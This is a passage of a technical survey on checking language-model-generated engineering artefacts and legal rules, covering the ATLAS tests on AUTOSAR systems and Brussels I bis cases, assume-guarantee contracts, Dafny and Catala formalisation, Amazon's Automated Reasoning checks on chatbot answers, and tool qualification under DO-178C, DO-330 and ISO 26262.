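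Of the 4,445 references, 96.4% pointed to an existing element. In the complex systems the share was 92.8%, which left 150 broken references, or 25 per system on average. The SHACL results were far worse, and Ma and colleagues attribute most of these failures to missing mandatory attributes and wrong local settings. No system passed when they added the SMT checks, which cover, for example, signal flow through the whole system.

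Experts also reviewed the systems and scored each tier out of five:

| | Traceability to requirements | Consistent dependencies | Matching types | Repair needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5 | 5 | 5 | Minor edits |
| Middle | 3 | 2 | 5 | Moderate edits |
| Complex | 2 | 1 | 5 | Partial rewrite |

The reported faults are in how components connect. In one middle-tier system, a diagnostics component both provided and required the same client-server interface, although AUTOSAR's diagnostics design keeps the two roles apart. Each port was correctly typed, and only the combination was wrong. The health monitor described earlier, which read working data instead of receiving status reports, came from a complex system. Fixing it means changing the monitored components as well as the monitor.

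All 20 ATLAS systems imported into ISOLAR-A, a commercial AUTOSAR tool, including those with broken references and those that needed a partial rewrite. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) notes that most evaluations of generated system models test grammar or single diagrams, not whether a production tool accepts the result. Import is a harder test, but passing it mainly shows that the tool can read the files.

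### Why no system passed

The SMT checks explain little of the zero in the last row of the results, because a system also had to satisfy the SHACL rules to pass. Only two files passed SHACL, which is too few for even one simple system, since each has at least three components with their own files. Nearly every system had therefore already failed, regardless of its SMT result.

The SHACL totals are also hard to interpret because they don't match the file counts. There are 57 results for the 52 simple files but only 63 for the 124 complex ones, so it is unclear what one pass represents, and comparing the rates between tiers would be unwise.

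More importantly, Ma and colleagues left the constraint texts out of GPT-5's prompts because too many constraints apply to each file. Without the rule in its prompt, a model may well omit a mandatory attribute. Many of these failures could probably have been avoided without longer prompts, because requiring an attribute is a local rule, like R1 (one interface per port), and the JSON schema could have enforced it during generation.

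The experts' ratings also conflict with the results of the automated checks. The experts gave the simple systems full marks and asked only for minor edits, yet 55 of 57 SHACL results were failures. They also gave full marks for matching types in every tier, but Ma and colleagues report that the SMT checks found connections between incompatible ports. The experts may have overlooked faults, or some of the extracted rules may be stricter than the standard. The SMT checks also reported circular dependencies, some of which may come from the two-way links that the complex systems were supposed to have. Someone would have to examine a sample of the failures by hand to determine their causes.

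GPT-5 generated each system once, and the scores are for those drafts, before any repair loop. The test had no comparison without a blueprint, so it can't show how much the blueprint helped. More capable models have since replaced GPT-5, and the choice of model can matter a lot. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), where language models write proofs for systems software in Rust, GPT-5 and the best model used the same agent software, but GPT-5 succeeded on 50% of the tasks and the best model on 94%. Proofs are a different task, but a gap this large makes any extrapolation from GPT-5 doubtful.

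The test by Ma and colleagues is evidence that structural validity is a weak proxy for correctness. A system can pass its schema, resolve nearly all its references and load into a commercial tool, and still need a partial rewrite. The test can't support their conclusion that current models cannot achieve consistency at this scale without repair, because the model never received the rules.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

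Rules such as R4 (at most 50 ms from pedal to brakes) escape checks on a single file because no file contains all the latencies. *Assume-guarantee contracts*, a long-established technique in formal methods, break such a rule into local ones. The contract of a component M has two parts: an assumption A about what M receives and a guarantee G about what M does. M satisfies the contract if:

M ∧ A ⇒ G

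In words, whenever M runs in surroundings that meet the assumption, the guarantee holds. If the surroundings break the assumption, M owes nothing. A rule about the whole system then follows from three conditions:

1. Every component satisfies its own contract.
2. Every assumption follows from the guarantees of other components, or from known facts about the surroundings.
3. The guarantees together imply the system rule.

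For R4, an engineer can split the 50 ms into latency budgets. The original components take 10, 25 and 12 ms, which leaves 3 ms to spare, and the engineer might give all of it to the controller. The controller can keep to its budget only if messages don't arrive too fast, so the contracts also need a rule about how often components send them:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nothing | Passes on the position within 10 ms and sends at most one message every 10 ms |
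| Controller | At most one message every 10 ms | Passes on the force within 28 ms and sends at most one message every 10 ms |
| Actuator | At most one message every 10 ms | Applies the force within 12 ms |

The budgets add up to exactly 50 ms, so the third condition holds. Different mistakes now fail in different places:

| Change | What fails |
|---|---|
| A new controller takes 30 ms | The controller breaks its own guarantee |
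| An engineer raises the controller's budget to 30 ms | The budgets total 52 ms |
| A new sensor contract allows a message every 5 ms | The controller's assumption no longer follows |

The last mistake would be easy to miss without contracts. Even if the new sensor is faster than the old one and the three stated latencies still total 47 ms, the controller might fall behind when messages arrive twice as often.

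Only the first condition requires looking inside a component. The other two compare contracts, which are much shorter than the files. This suits a language model that writes one file at a time. While the model writes the controller's file, the software needs to enforce only "at most 28", and a mask can enforce that limit on a single number without access to the other files. The number must still describe the real hardware. ATLAS's blueprint would be a natural place for such contracts because it already declares the interfaces that components share, though not rules such as the separation between clients and servers.

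R3, which forbids cycles, can also become a local rule. The blueprint could assign level 1 to the sensor, 2 to the controller and 3 to the actuator, and allow connections only from a lower level to a higher one. A program can then check each connection separately, because permitted connections cannot form a cycle.

Contracts reject some good designs. A system with a 6 ms sensor, a 30 ms controller and a 12 ms actuator takes 48 ms and satisfies R4, but the controller exceeds its budget. An engineer has to notice this and move 2 ms from the sensor's budget to the controller's.

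Circular reasoning is a subtler danger. Suppose the controller guarantees a valid force if the actuator reports a valid status, and the actuator guarantees a valid status if it receives a valid force. Each component's assumption follows from the other's guarantee, but both can keep their contracts while exchanging only invalid signals. Engineers can rule this out by requiring valid signals at the start and making each guarantee depend only on earlier inputs.

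### Language models as authors of contracts

A component's contract must be strong enough for its neighbours to rely on and weak enough for the component to meet. DafnyCOMP, a benchmark introduced in *Re:Form* (2025), tests whether language models can find such contracts for programs. In Dafny, a method's contract consists of preconditions, which are its assumptions, and postconditions, which are its guarantees. When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using only the called method's contract, not its code.

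Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, removed the contracts from 300 verified programs in which two to five functions pass results along a chain. The language model had to restore them so that the whole program verified. In one example, a function adds up the digits of a number, but the model's contract doesn't guarantee a non-negative result. The next function requires a non-negative input, so verification fails even though both functions are correct. The braking system would have the same problem if the sensor always took 10 ms but its contract set no time limit.

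Of the 13 models tested, the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7% of the programs with eight attempts at each, and most solved less than 1%. Xu and colleagues give an average of 3.69%, but the scores in their table average about 1.3%. The published 2026 version of *Local Success Does Not Compose* adds 100 programs with branching calls and reports a best score of 2% on the chains. In a sample of 900 failures from the first version, 39% were due to contracts that did not carry enough information from one function to the next.

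The way Xu and colleagues built their benchmark is evidence against their suggestion that the architecture of language models causes the low scores. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the reference programs, including their contracts, by translating Python. When it translated whole programs at once, fewer than 5% verified. When it worked on small fragments and received Dafny's error messages for up to ten rounds, 564 of 1,200 programs verified. The same model solved only 3.3% of the benchmark, where it had no such feedback. The two tasks differ, because when translating, the model could also shape the code to suit its contracts. Even so, the low scores seem to be due in large part to the way the model had to work.

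The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, and there seem to be no published DafnyCOMP scores for the newest models. *AxDafny* (2026) presents a newer system that uses the verifier's feedback to repair its Dafny programs, but evaluates it on other benchmarks. One is DafnyBench, which mostly tests single functions. Xu and colleagues report a verification rate of about 68% on it.

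*ConVer* (2026) does test composition. It has a language model propose a contract for each function of a C program, checks the contracts with a conventional verifier and refines those that fail. It verified 82% to 96% of 45 programs, depending on the language model, and 46% to 64% of the programs in two harder sets. These rates are far higher than those for DafnyCOMP, but *ConVer* handles one final assertion per program, so its contracts need only be strong enough to prove that assertion. DafnyCOMP's programs keep their original assertions and loop invariants, and the new contracts must support all of them.

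Contracts can also pass vacuously, for instance if every method has the impossible precondition "false".

Contracts written in plain English are easier to produce but less dependable. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) has language models summarise each function and then judge memory safety from the summaries. On one set of 1,711 programs, this method reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms from 153 to 96 but increased a smaller Qwen model's from 63 to 137. According to the paper, a summary with a missing condition can amplify errors, because every function that relies on it inherits the mistake. A missing condition in a formal contract usually causes a proof to fail instead, which is inconvenient but safe.

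### Contracts for an infant incubator

*Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to a complete design model. The team works at the aerospace company Collins, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. The test case is the Isolette, an infant incubator whose requirements come from a 2009 handbook by the US aviation regulator.

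The design is in SysML v2, the newer version of the general notation for systems. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads the English requirements and adds contracts in GUMBO, a contract language for such models. A simplified contract for the heater looks like this:

```
case HEAT_ON:
  assume temperature < lowerLimit;
  guarantee heat == On;
```

Here "assume" specifies when the case applies. Another requirement is that the heater stay unchanged while the temperature is within the desired range. The contract for this requirement needs a variable that stores the previous command, because "unchanged" is defined relative to that command.

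HAMR, a conventional generator, turns the model into skeleton code, and a verifier called Logika checks the finished code against the contracts. A separate integration check compares the assumptions at connected ports, which is the second condition above. In a recorded session, this check found a problem with these assumptions, and the agent used the check's report to repair it.

Codex also receives *meta-rules*, instructions that experts refine from successful examples. One of them explains how to turn "if this condition holds, the output shall have this value" into a GUMBO case. The system produced more than 40 contracts with these rules. The abstract of *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* reports that all the Isolette's application code verified in 25 minutes, using about 4 million tokens. The baselines read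 nearly 19 million tokens in 33 minutes and produced no verified code.

The result shows that the whole chain can work, from English through contracts to verified code. The comparison with the baselines is less informative. Without meta-rules, Codex couldn't complete a single GUMBO block in SysML v2, apparently because its training data contained too little GUMBO. The meta-rules were therefore useful for teaching it an obscure notation, but the comparison provides little evidence about whether contracts make systems more consistent. The recorded runs before and after the meta-rules also used different versions of Codex.

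Experts also used the Isolette to develop the meta-rules, so the test doesn't show how well the rules transfer to a new system. The application code was predefined, and the agent adapted and repaired it. The increase in tasks completed per unit of time is 58-fold in the abstract, but about 28-fold when calculated from the charted values of 0.06 and 1.67. Tahat and colleagues plan a test on another company's system, which would be much stronger evidence.

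### Keeping models consistent when requirements change

Contracts show whether the current parts fit together. Engineers also need to know which parts to revisit when a requirement changes. If R4's limit drops from 50 to 40 ms, they have to revise the three budgets and probably one or two components.

RADIANT, Wei and colleagues' system for generating state machines, addresses this by recording links as it builds the models. An engineer writes only the requirements. Language models then produce a list of concepts, a modelling language for the domain, a system model in that language and a model of the system's behaviour. Each stage uses several agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions. One drafts the model, another checks it, and a third links each requirement to the model elements that came from it.

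The links identify individual elements and their versions, so a program can trace a changed requirement into every generated model. Many conventional tools link only to a whole model, which an engineer then has to search by hand.

Wei and colleagues tested RADIANT on an underwater vehicle with three language models. Splitting the work among agents reliably made more of the output syntactically valid than using a single agent, but it improved the semantics with only some of the models. In a study with only six participants, development was 10 to 15 times faster than manual modelling.

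*Model-Driven Automation of Cyber-Physical Systems via AADL and LLMs* (Wahab and Azim, 2026) reports similar savings for AADL, a language for describing the hardware and software of embedded systems. The method generates an AADL model from English requirements and then code. It cut development time by an average of 70% in case studies that included drones and smart buildings. Syntax accuracy was above 88%. Neither figure measures whether the components fit together, and ATLAS's results are a reason not to infer this from syntax accuracy.

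RADIANT's change analysis, which Wei and colleagues describe as exact, is exact only relative to the recorded links, and a language model writes those links. If the model had linked R4 to the sensor and the controller but not to the actuator, the analysis would list two budgets to revise instead of three, with no sign that one was missing. Contracts provide a partial safeguard. Suppose the engineer cuts the two listed budgets to 8 and 22 ms, believing that their 30 ms total is well within the new limit. The actuator still has its 12 ms, so a program that adds up all the budgets would get 42 ms and reject the revision.

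## Legal rules and written policies

Statutes exist only as text, without a published meta-model like AUTOSAR's, so someone has to define what a legal decision contains before a program can check one. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) uses handwritten Python classes for this definition, and a language model fills them in from legal paragraphs.

The inputs to legal rules are also harder to obtain. A car component's latency can be read from a file, but establishing whether a person has their "domicile" in Germany requires a legal argument, which lawyers can disagree about.

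### A dispute over a house

Ma and colleagues tested ATLAS on Brussels I bis, the EU regulation that determines which country's courts hear a cross-border civil case. Suppose that Ana and Ben both claim to own a house in Portugal, and Ana wants to sue. ATLAS would handle the case in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the parties, their roles and the *connecting factors*, which are facts that tie the case to a country.
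2. The system links each factor to an article of the regulation.
3. Schema-constrained generation makes the model choose one article by a fixed order of precedence before it writes its reasons.
4. A program checks the decision against the encoded rules and repairs violations.
5. If a precondition is missing, the system has to abstain.

The second step might produce this list:

| Connecting factor | Article | Courts |
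|---|---|---|
| The house is in Portugal | 24, exclusive jurisdiction | Portugal |
| A contract between Ana and Ben names the courts of Paris | 25, agreement | France |
| Ben's domicile is in Germany | 4, general jurisdiction | Germany |

ATLAS ranks exclusive jurisdiction first and agreements second. Stays because another court already has the case come third, followed by special jurisdiction, such as jurisdiction based on where a contract must be performed. General jurisdiction and the defendant's appearance in court come last. Article 24 therefore determines jurisdiction, and Ana has to sue in Portugal.

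If Ana only wanted her deposit back, ownership would not be at issue and Article 24 would not apply. ATLAS would next consider the Paris clause. Such clauses have to meet requirements of form, and ATLAS must not rely on this one unless the facts show that it meets them.

### Results on 60 cases

Ma and colleagues tested the same language model in three set-ups, using 60 cases that an expert in European civil procedure wrote for the test. Plain prompting gave the model only the facts, retrieval added the articles that seemed relevant, and ATLAS used the whole pipeline.

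| Set-up | Legal correctness | Citation precision | Abstention quality | Schema compliance | Rule compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.500 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Retrieval | 0.300 | 0.428 | 0.800 | Not reported | Not reported |
| ATLAS | 0.467 | 0.778 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A decision counted as legally correct if both its conclusion and its type of jurisdiction were right. ATLAS was legally correct in 28 cases, retrieval in 18 and plain prompting in 12. Citation precision is the share of cited articles that belong in the answer, so it doesn't count relevant articles that a system leaves out.

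The ten-case lead over retrieval may be partly due to chance. ATLAS also had the order of precedence built in, while the other two set-ups apparently did not receive it, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of enforcing the order from the benefit of knowing it. Including the same order in the retrieval prompt would have made the comparison fairer.

ATLAS's explicit rule on abstaining brought no improvement over retrieval. One likely reason is that such a rule takes effect only if the model records the precondition as missing. If the model assumes that Ana and Ben signed the Paris clause, the rule is not triggered. Ma and colleagues call the test a feasibility probe and do not claim that the system is ready for use.

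### How a wrong decision passes every check

ATLAS got 32 of the 60 cases wrong, and all 32 decisions satisfied every encoded rule. Ma and colleagues also found that in 56 of the 60 cases, the type of jurisdiction matched the strongest article the system had cited, so at least 28 of the wrong decisions were consistent with their own citations. Most of the errors therefore probably arose earlier, when the model classified the facts or linked them to articles.

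Ana's claim for her deposit shows how this can happen. If the model treats it as a claim to ownership because it concerns a house, Article 24 applies and the answer is Portugal. The right answer is France, but the check passes because Article 24 does outrank the Paris clause.

Lawyers find this classification hard too. In a 1994 case under an earlier version of the rule, a father sued his son in England over a flat in Antibes. The father had paid for it, and the son was its registered owner. The European Court of Justice held that the claim concerned the son's duties to his father as a trustee, not a right in the property itself, so the French courts did not have exclusive jurisdiction. "Domicile" can be just as difficult. The regulation leaves the definition for individuals to national law, so a defendant who works in Berlin and has a family home in Vienna might be domiciled in both countries.

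The encoded rules can also be wrong. ATLAS ranks an agreement above an appearance in court, but under Article 26, a defendant who takes part in a case without contesting jurisdiction generally gives that court jurisdiction. The article makes an exception for exclusive jurisdiction under Article 24 but not for agreements. If Ana sued for her deposit in Spain and Ben defended the case without objecting, the Spanish court could hear it, but ATLAS's ranking would still select France. ATLAS also ranks special jurisdiction above the defendant's domicile, although the regulation generally lets the claimant choose between them. A decision that repeated either mistake would get full marks for rule compliance.

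### Open-textured terms as inputs

Terms such as "domicile" are called *open-textured* because applying them depends on judgement and earlier cases. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) separates these terms from the logic. It models Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, which lets an insolvency practitioner undo certain transactions that harmed creditors, such as a director selling the company car to himself months before the bankruptcy.

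Boven and colleagues wrote the logic by hand in Catala, a programming language for statutes, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. According to *Catala* (2021), the language makes it easy to state a general case and its exceptions, as laws do. The program leaves three questions open: whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it harmed creditors, and whether those involved knew or should have known that it would. Language models answer each question yes or no, using passages from a collection of 846 Dutch judgments.

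With each of the three language models, the verdicts were correct in six or seven of ten cases, while tossing a coin would average five. Most of the cases came from a law journal that selects noteworthy ones, so they are probably harder than routine cases. Knowledge was by far the weakest point, and supplying more judgments had no clear effect on accuracy.

In one case, all three models found that the debtor's knowledge was unproven, so the program reached the wrong verdict even though it applied the law correctly. The court had treated the knowledge as established because the other side had not sufficiently disputed it, but this was hard to infer from the facts the models received. One model's explanation also placed a transaction from 2005 within a year of a bankruptcy in 2009. This error did not affect the verdict because the program compared the dates itself. In another case, two models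 cited the same judgment for opposite conclusions about whether creditors had suffered.

*PL-Guard* (2026) translates written chatbot policies into ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. It uses separate terms for concepts such as a harmful request or a harmless context. A doubtful case therefore does not have to be treated as a definite yes or no, but a wrong probability still leads to a wrong result.

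### Statutes translated by language models

Writing law as code by hand takes hours per section, according to Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, and the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages. They tested language models, all now old, on 89 provisions of French law that people had already translated into Catala. GPT-4.1 wrote valid syntax 2.2% of the time without examples and 88.8% with 16. The best models they trained on Catala reached 93.3%.

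Lorenzo and colleagues compared the drafts with the human translations but did not run the drafts on test cases, so the percentages don't show how often the drafts would apply the law correctly. In one draft, the model left out an exception that the French text introduces with "sauf" ("except"). In others, it added dates that aren't in the provision.

Tax calculations allow a better test because the right answer is a number. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a system that turns each cell of a US tax form into a function and corrects the functions by running them on sample returns with known values. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) reports strong results with US tax statutes that people had translated into Prolog, a logic programming language. Smaller models solved hardly any cases when they also had to translate some of the rules, but OpenAI's o3 did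 best in that set-up. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that LLM-generated Prolog was a usable starting point but contained many errors.

Researchers usually grade programs that encode legal rules against answers from someone who has read the same law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, objects that the program and the answers may then contain the same misreading. Bae used 10,901 yearly records in which Korean listed companies stated whether they were small or medium enterprises, a status that brings tax and other benefits.

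Bae's hand-written rule initially agreed with 83–86% of the records. Adding one transitional provision raised agreement to 89–90%. The provision let companies keep their old status until March 2018 and appears in the notes at the end of an amending decree rather than in the main text. A grader who had also overlooked it would have marked the first version as correct.

The meaning of that provision is disputed. Its two possible readings gave different results for 189 records, 130 of which matched Bae's reading. This is evidence of how companies applied the law, but it doesn't settle what the law means, since companies can misjudge their own status. When language models wrote the rules, giving them the right provisions seemed to improve agreement with the records less than agreement with Bae's reading, although Bae attributes part of this difference to the way the comparison works.

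### When a text has two readings

A program has to commit to one reading of an ambiguous law. To find out where this choice matters, Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law. A solver then searched for combinations of facts on which two versions gave different answers. Among pairs of versions with enough shared conditions to compare, about half differed in at least one situation. One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, then turned selected differences into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

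In one scenario, the police buy a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four formalisations of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibit the system and four allow it. They differ on an exception for law enforcement, which some limit to lawfully acquired data. Published legal commentary is divided on the same point, so the models' disagreement reflects a real ambiguity.

Another disagreement came from an ordinary mistake. The law on unfair contract terms makes the supplier prove that a term was individually negotiated, but one model turned this rule about proof into an extra condition. A lawyer can recognise both problems quickly once the solver has found the right case. However, two models made the same further mistake in this provision, so comparing them could not reveal it.

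Round-trip checks have a similar limit because they can miss translation errors. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They evaluated this method on two Texas statutory codes. If the first translation into logic is wrong but the English describes it accurately, the second will repeat the error and the two versions will match. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, and *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses disagreement to find hidden ambiguity in requirements for medical devices.

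### Checking a chatbot's answers against a policy

Amazon sells a service that uses such disagreement as a reason to withhold approval. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the service, called Automated Reasoning checks. Language models first translate a company's policy into a set of formulas, M. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. If the translations don't agree, the service reports an ambiguity. Otherwise, an SMT solver tests whether the conclusion must be true:

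M ∧ P ⊨ C

In one example, a senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. The usual price after the discount and tax is $35.75, but visitors can also buy credits below face value, which brings the cost down to $35.34. The solver finds this possibility and does not approve the answer.

An and colleagues tested the service three times on each of 563 answers to questions about written policies, for a total of 1,689 decisions. For comparison, they asked language models to judge the answers directly.

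| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three matching translations | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Three language models as judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
| One language model as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |

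An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4%, which is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals (1 − 10/1,689). A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Someone relying on an approval needs the figure in the last column, which shows that about one approval in 18 was wrong. The service approved far fewer wrong answers than the judges did, but it also approved only 15% of the correct ones. An and colleagues consider this tradeoff reasonable in regulated industries, because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person.

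Nobody had reviewed the translated policies in that test. In a smaller study, people spent several hours correcting the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins by refusing refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and only later lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation had made the first rule absolute, so it contradicted the exceptions. The policy also didn't specify whether a five-hour delay entitles passengers to a refund if they flew anyway.

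After the corrections, the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test contained only 18 answers that the service should have rejected, and the reviewers had already used some of the tests while making corrections. The service could therefore still have a substantial error rate on new questions.

Some policy terms have no exact meaning. *interwhen* (2026) presents a system that turns policies into checking programs, with proofs in Lean that each program matches its formal specification. The paper gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of an especially difficult kind of rule. A company could replace the phrase with "within 24 hours" and check that exactly, but someone with authority over the policy would have to choose the number.

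## Evidence, tool qualification and certification

Choosing a number, such as 24 hours for a reply or 50 ms for the brakes, settles what a rule means. In a regulated project, the engineers must then convince someone who took no part in the design that the product meets the rule.

For R4, the 50 ms limit, an assessor would want links from the requirement to the latencies in the design, and from there to the code and the tests. The links must also run backwards, so that the assessor can spot any function that no requirement calls for. The assessor also needs evidence that the limit holds, and for the most critical software, someone other than its author must check it. If a program does the checking, there must be a reason to trust its results.

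DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, scales its demands to the harm a failure could cause. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, a project must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with an independent check. Level D has 26 objectives, two of which need an independent check.

The general industrial standard IEC 61508 and its automotive counterpart ISO 26262 also require engineers to analyse the effects of every change, as Wei and colleagues note in their RADIANT paper. They cite surveys in which 61% of companies managed requirements with only word processors and spreadsheets, and nearly 65% of practitioners found changing requirements a significant challenge. Generated links would save much of this work, although somebody still has to check them.

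### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C does not require developers to qualify a tool if people verify everything it produces. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a project must qualify the tool under the companion document DO-330 if it wants to rely on the output without full manual verification. An aircraft maker can therefore let a language model draft code today, provided that the draft gets all the reviews and tests that a person's code would get. Skipping some of those checks is harder, because the maker would then have to qualify the tool.

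How demanding the qualification is depends on what an error in the tool could do. TQL-1 is the strictest level and TQL-5 the lightest:

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It performs a check, and the project drops other work because of the result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
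| It performs a check and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model that writes a flight controller belongs in the top row if nobody fully verifies its code, while a program that only adds up latencies belongs in the bottom row. At Level A, relying on the checker instead of the generator can therefore reduce the required tool qualification by up to four levels, which is the strongest practical argument for the pipelines in this field.

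Even a checker takes considerable work to qualify. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the ESBMC software verifier, says DO-330 would require a document defining the tool's intended behaviour and coverage limits, a plan for verifying the tool, a process for handling anomalies, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. Each release that changes the verifier's capabilities may need to be qualified again. DO-330 isn't limited to aircraft, and Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* notes that projects under ISO 26262 can also use it.

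ISO 26262 has its own scheme, which asks whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or hide one, and how likely the project is to notice. If such a fault could do harm, the tool gets one of three tool confidence levels:

| Confidence that the project would prevent or detect the tool's error | Level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | None |
| Medium | TCL2 | Required |
| Low | TCL3 | Required, with stricter methods |

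A language model that drafts ARXML could introduce errors, so confidence in its output depends on the later checks. An XSD check alone can't justify high confidence. In ATLAS's test on 20 systems, every file passed the XSD check, including those from systems that needed a partial rewrite. Validators for references and timing add confidence, but only for the errors their rules describe.

IEC 61508 classifies tools by their influence on the running program. A text editor is in class T1, a test tool in T2 and a code generator in T3. A language model built into the editor would therefore move from T1 to T3 once it wrote code. For a T3 tool, the project needs evidence that it works as documented, or measures that control the failures its faults could cause.

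### Proofs in place of tests

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows a proof to replace some reviews and tests. Developers must state the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning. They must also justify that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false, and justify every assumption. The finite ranges that FORGE gives its variables for the FDR4 model checker are such assumptions and would need to be justified. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary because a proof about source code does not show how the processor behaves.

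Certified aircraft already depend on proofs. Airbus used them in place of some unit tests of A380 software, before DO-333 existed. Aircraft software also includes code produced by conventional generators that their makers have qualified. In both cases, people wrote the program or the design model it was generated from.

Wei and colleagues match FORGE's results from Dafny, FDR4 and Isabelle to forms of evidence that the standards recognise, and describe machine-checked theorem proving as the most rigorous. They also say that these results don't amount to certification, since a project would still need evidence about its development process, validated requirements, independence, version control, qualified tools and a review of the whole argument. Ma and colleagues likewise do not claim that ATLAS can certify anything without supervision.

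### Regulators on generative tools

Most regulatory work on AI in 2025 and 2026 concerned AI inside products rather than AI that helps to build them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the rules cover machine learning systems that assist people or team up with them, and leave generative AI to a later extension. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a draft that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

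In a paper for the UN's civil aviation organisation, EASA expects near-term uses of AI to be incremental. Its examples include tools that reveal patterns in large data sets, prioritise safety information or help identify emerging risks. It also warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, which matters to any project that relies on a frequently updated language model.

In *AI-Based Tooling*, a talk from the software company Wind River, Charrier (2026) argues that an AI tool cannot earn certification credit without human involvement until the qualification standard changes. His reasons are that AI output is probabilistic, that the tool's training may be unknown, and that nobody may be able to explain its decisions or estimate its error rates. These are good reasons not to trust a generator, but they matter less when a conventional checker decides what to accept, although the concern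 about error rates then applies to the checker.

A technical report, ISO/IEC (2024), covers the use of AI to design and develop safety-related functions. BSI describes a series in preparation, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose scope also includes using AI to verify such functions. ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical products, reports in *AI-based Tooling* (2026) that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. According to the ISO/IEC project record, the part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. ELISA also lists an aviation standard, ED-324, for publication at the end of 2026. The group developing it, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, deals mainly with aeronautical systems that contain AI.

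In the United States, the FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) governs the agency's own employees and contractors, so it doesn't determine which tools an aircraft maker may use. *BWB and AI*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, states that the FAA has no rule or advisory circular for assessing an AI-based aircraft design. The firm expects the agency to treat AI output as ordinary design data that must meet the existing requirements. This is one firm's opinion, but it fits how DO-178C treats the output of unqualified tools.

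### Qualifying the generator or checking each output

Qualifying a language model as a generator looks very hard. DO-330 expects developers to derive a tool's design from stated requirements and test it against them, but nobody derives a model's billions of parameters that way. EASA similarly notes that the behaviour of systems that learn from data is difficult to describe through a chain of increasingly detailed requirements. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that the models advance rapidly and each new version would need a lengthy and expensive requalification.

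Checking each output avoids having to requalify the language model when it changes, since the checker can stay the same. Wei and colleagues give this as one reason for having Claude write Java. They could have had the model write a design in RoboChart, a notation for robot controllers, and used a generator to turn it into C. The generator would then have needed qualification because it produced the certified code. In FORGE, the product is Java that a developer can read, and the transformations only provide evidence about it.

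However, a qualified code generator gives a project reason to believe that the code does everything the design model specifies, while a checker for R1 to R4 covers only those four rules. To replace qualification entirely, the checks have to cover everything the assessor would otherwise have credited to the generator.

For conventional generators and compilers, a separate program can compare each output with its input and try to prove that the two have the same meaning (*translation validation*). But a language model's input is a paragraph of English, which has no formal meaning, so somebody has to write formal requirements first. The guarantee then covers only what those requirements state.

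### Proof-carrying code

The idea of trusting a check instead of an author is about thirty years old. In the mid-1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee wanted an operating system to run code from strangers safely, such as a filter that selects network packets. In their scheme, called *proof-carrying code*, the system's owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that a filter may read only the current packet. The process then has four steps:

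1. The supplier writes the filter and a proof that it obeys the policy.
2. The owner's software reads the filter and derives a logical formula from it. If the formula is true, the filter obeys the policy.
3. A small checker tests whether the supplier's proof really proves that formula.
4. If it does, the system runs the filter without further checks.

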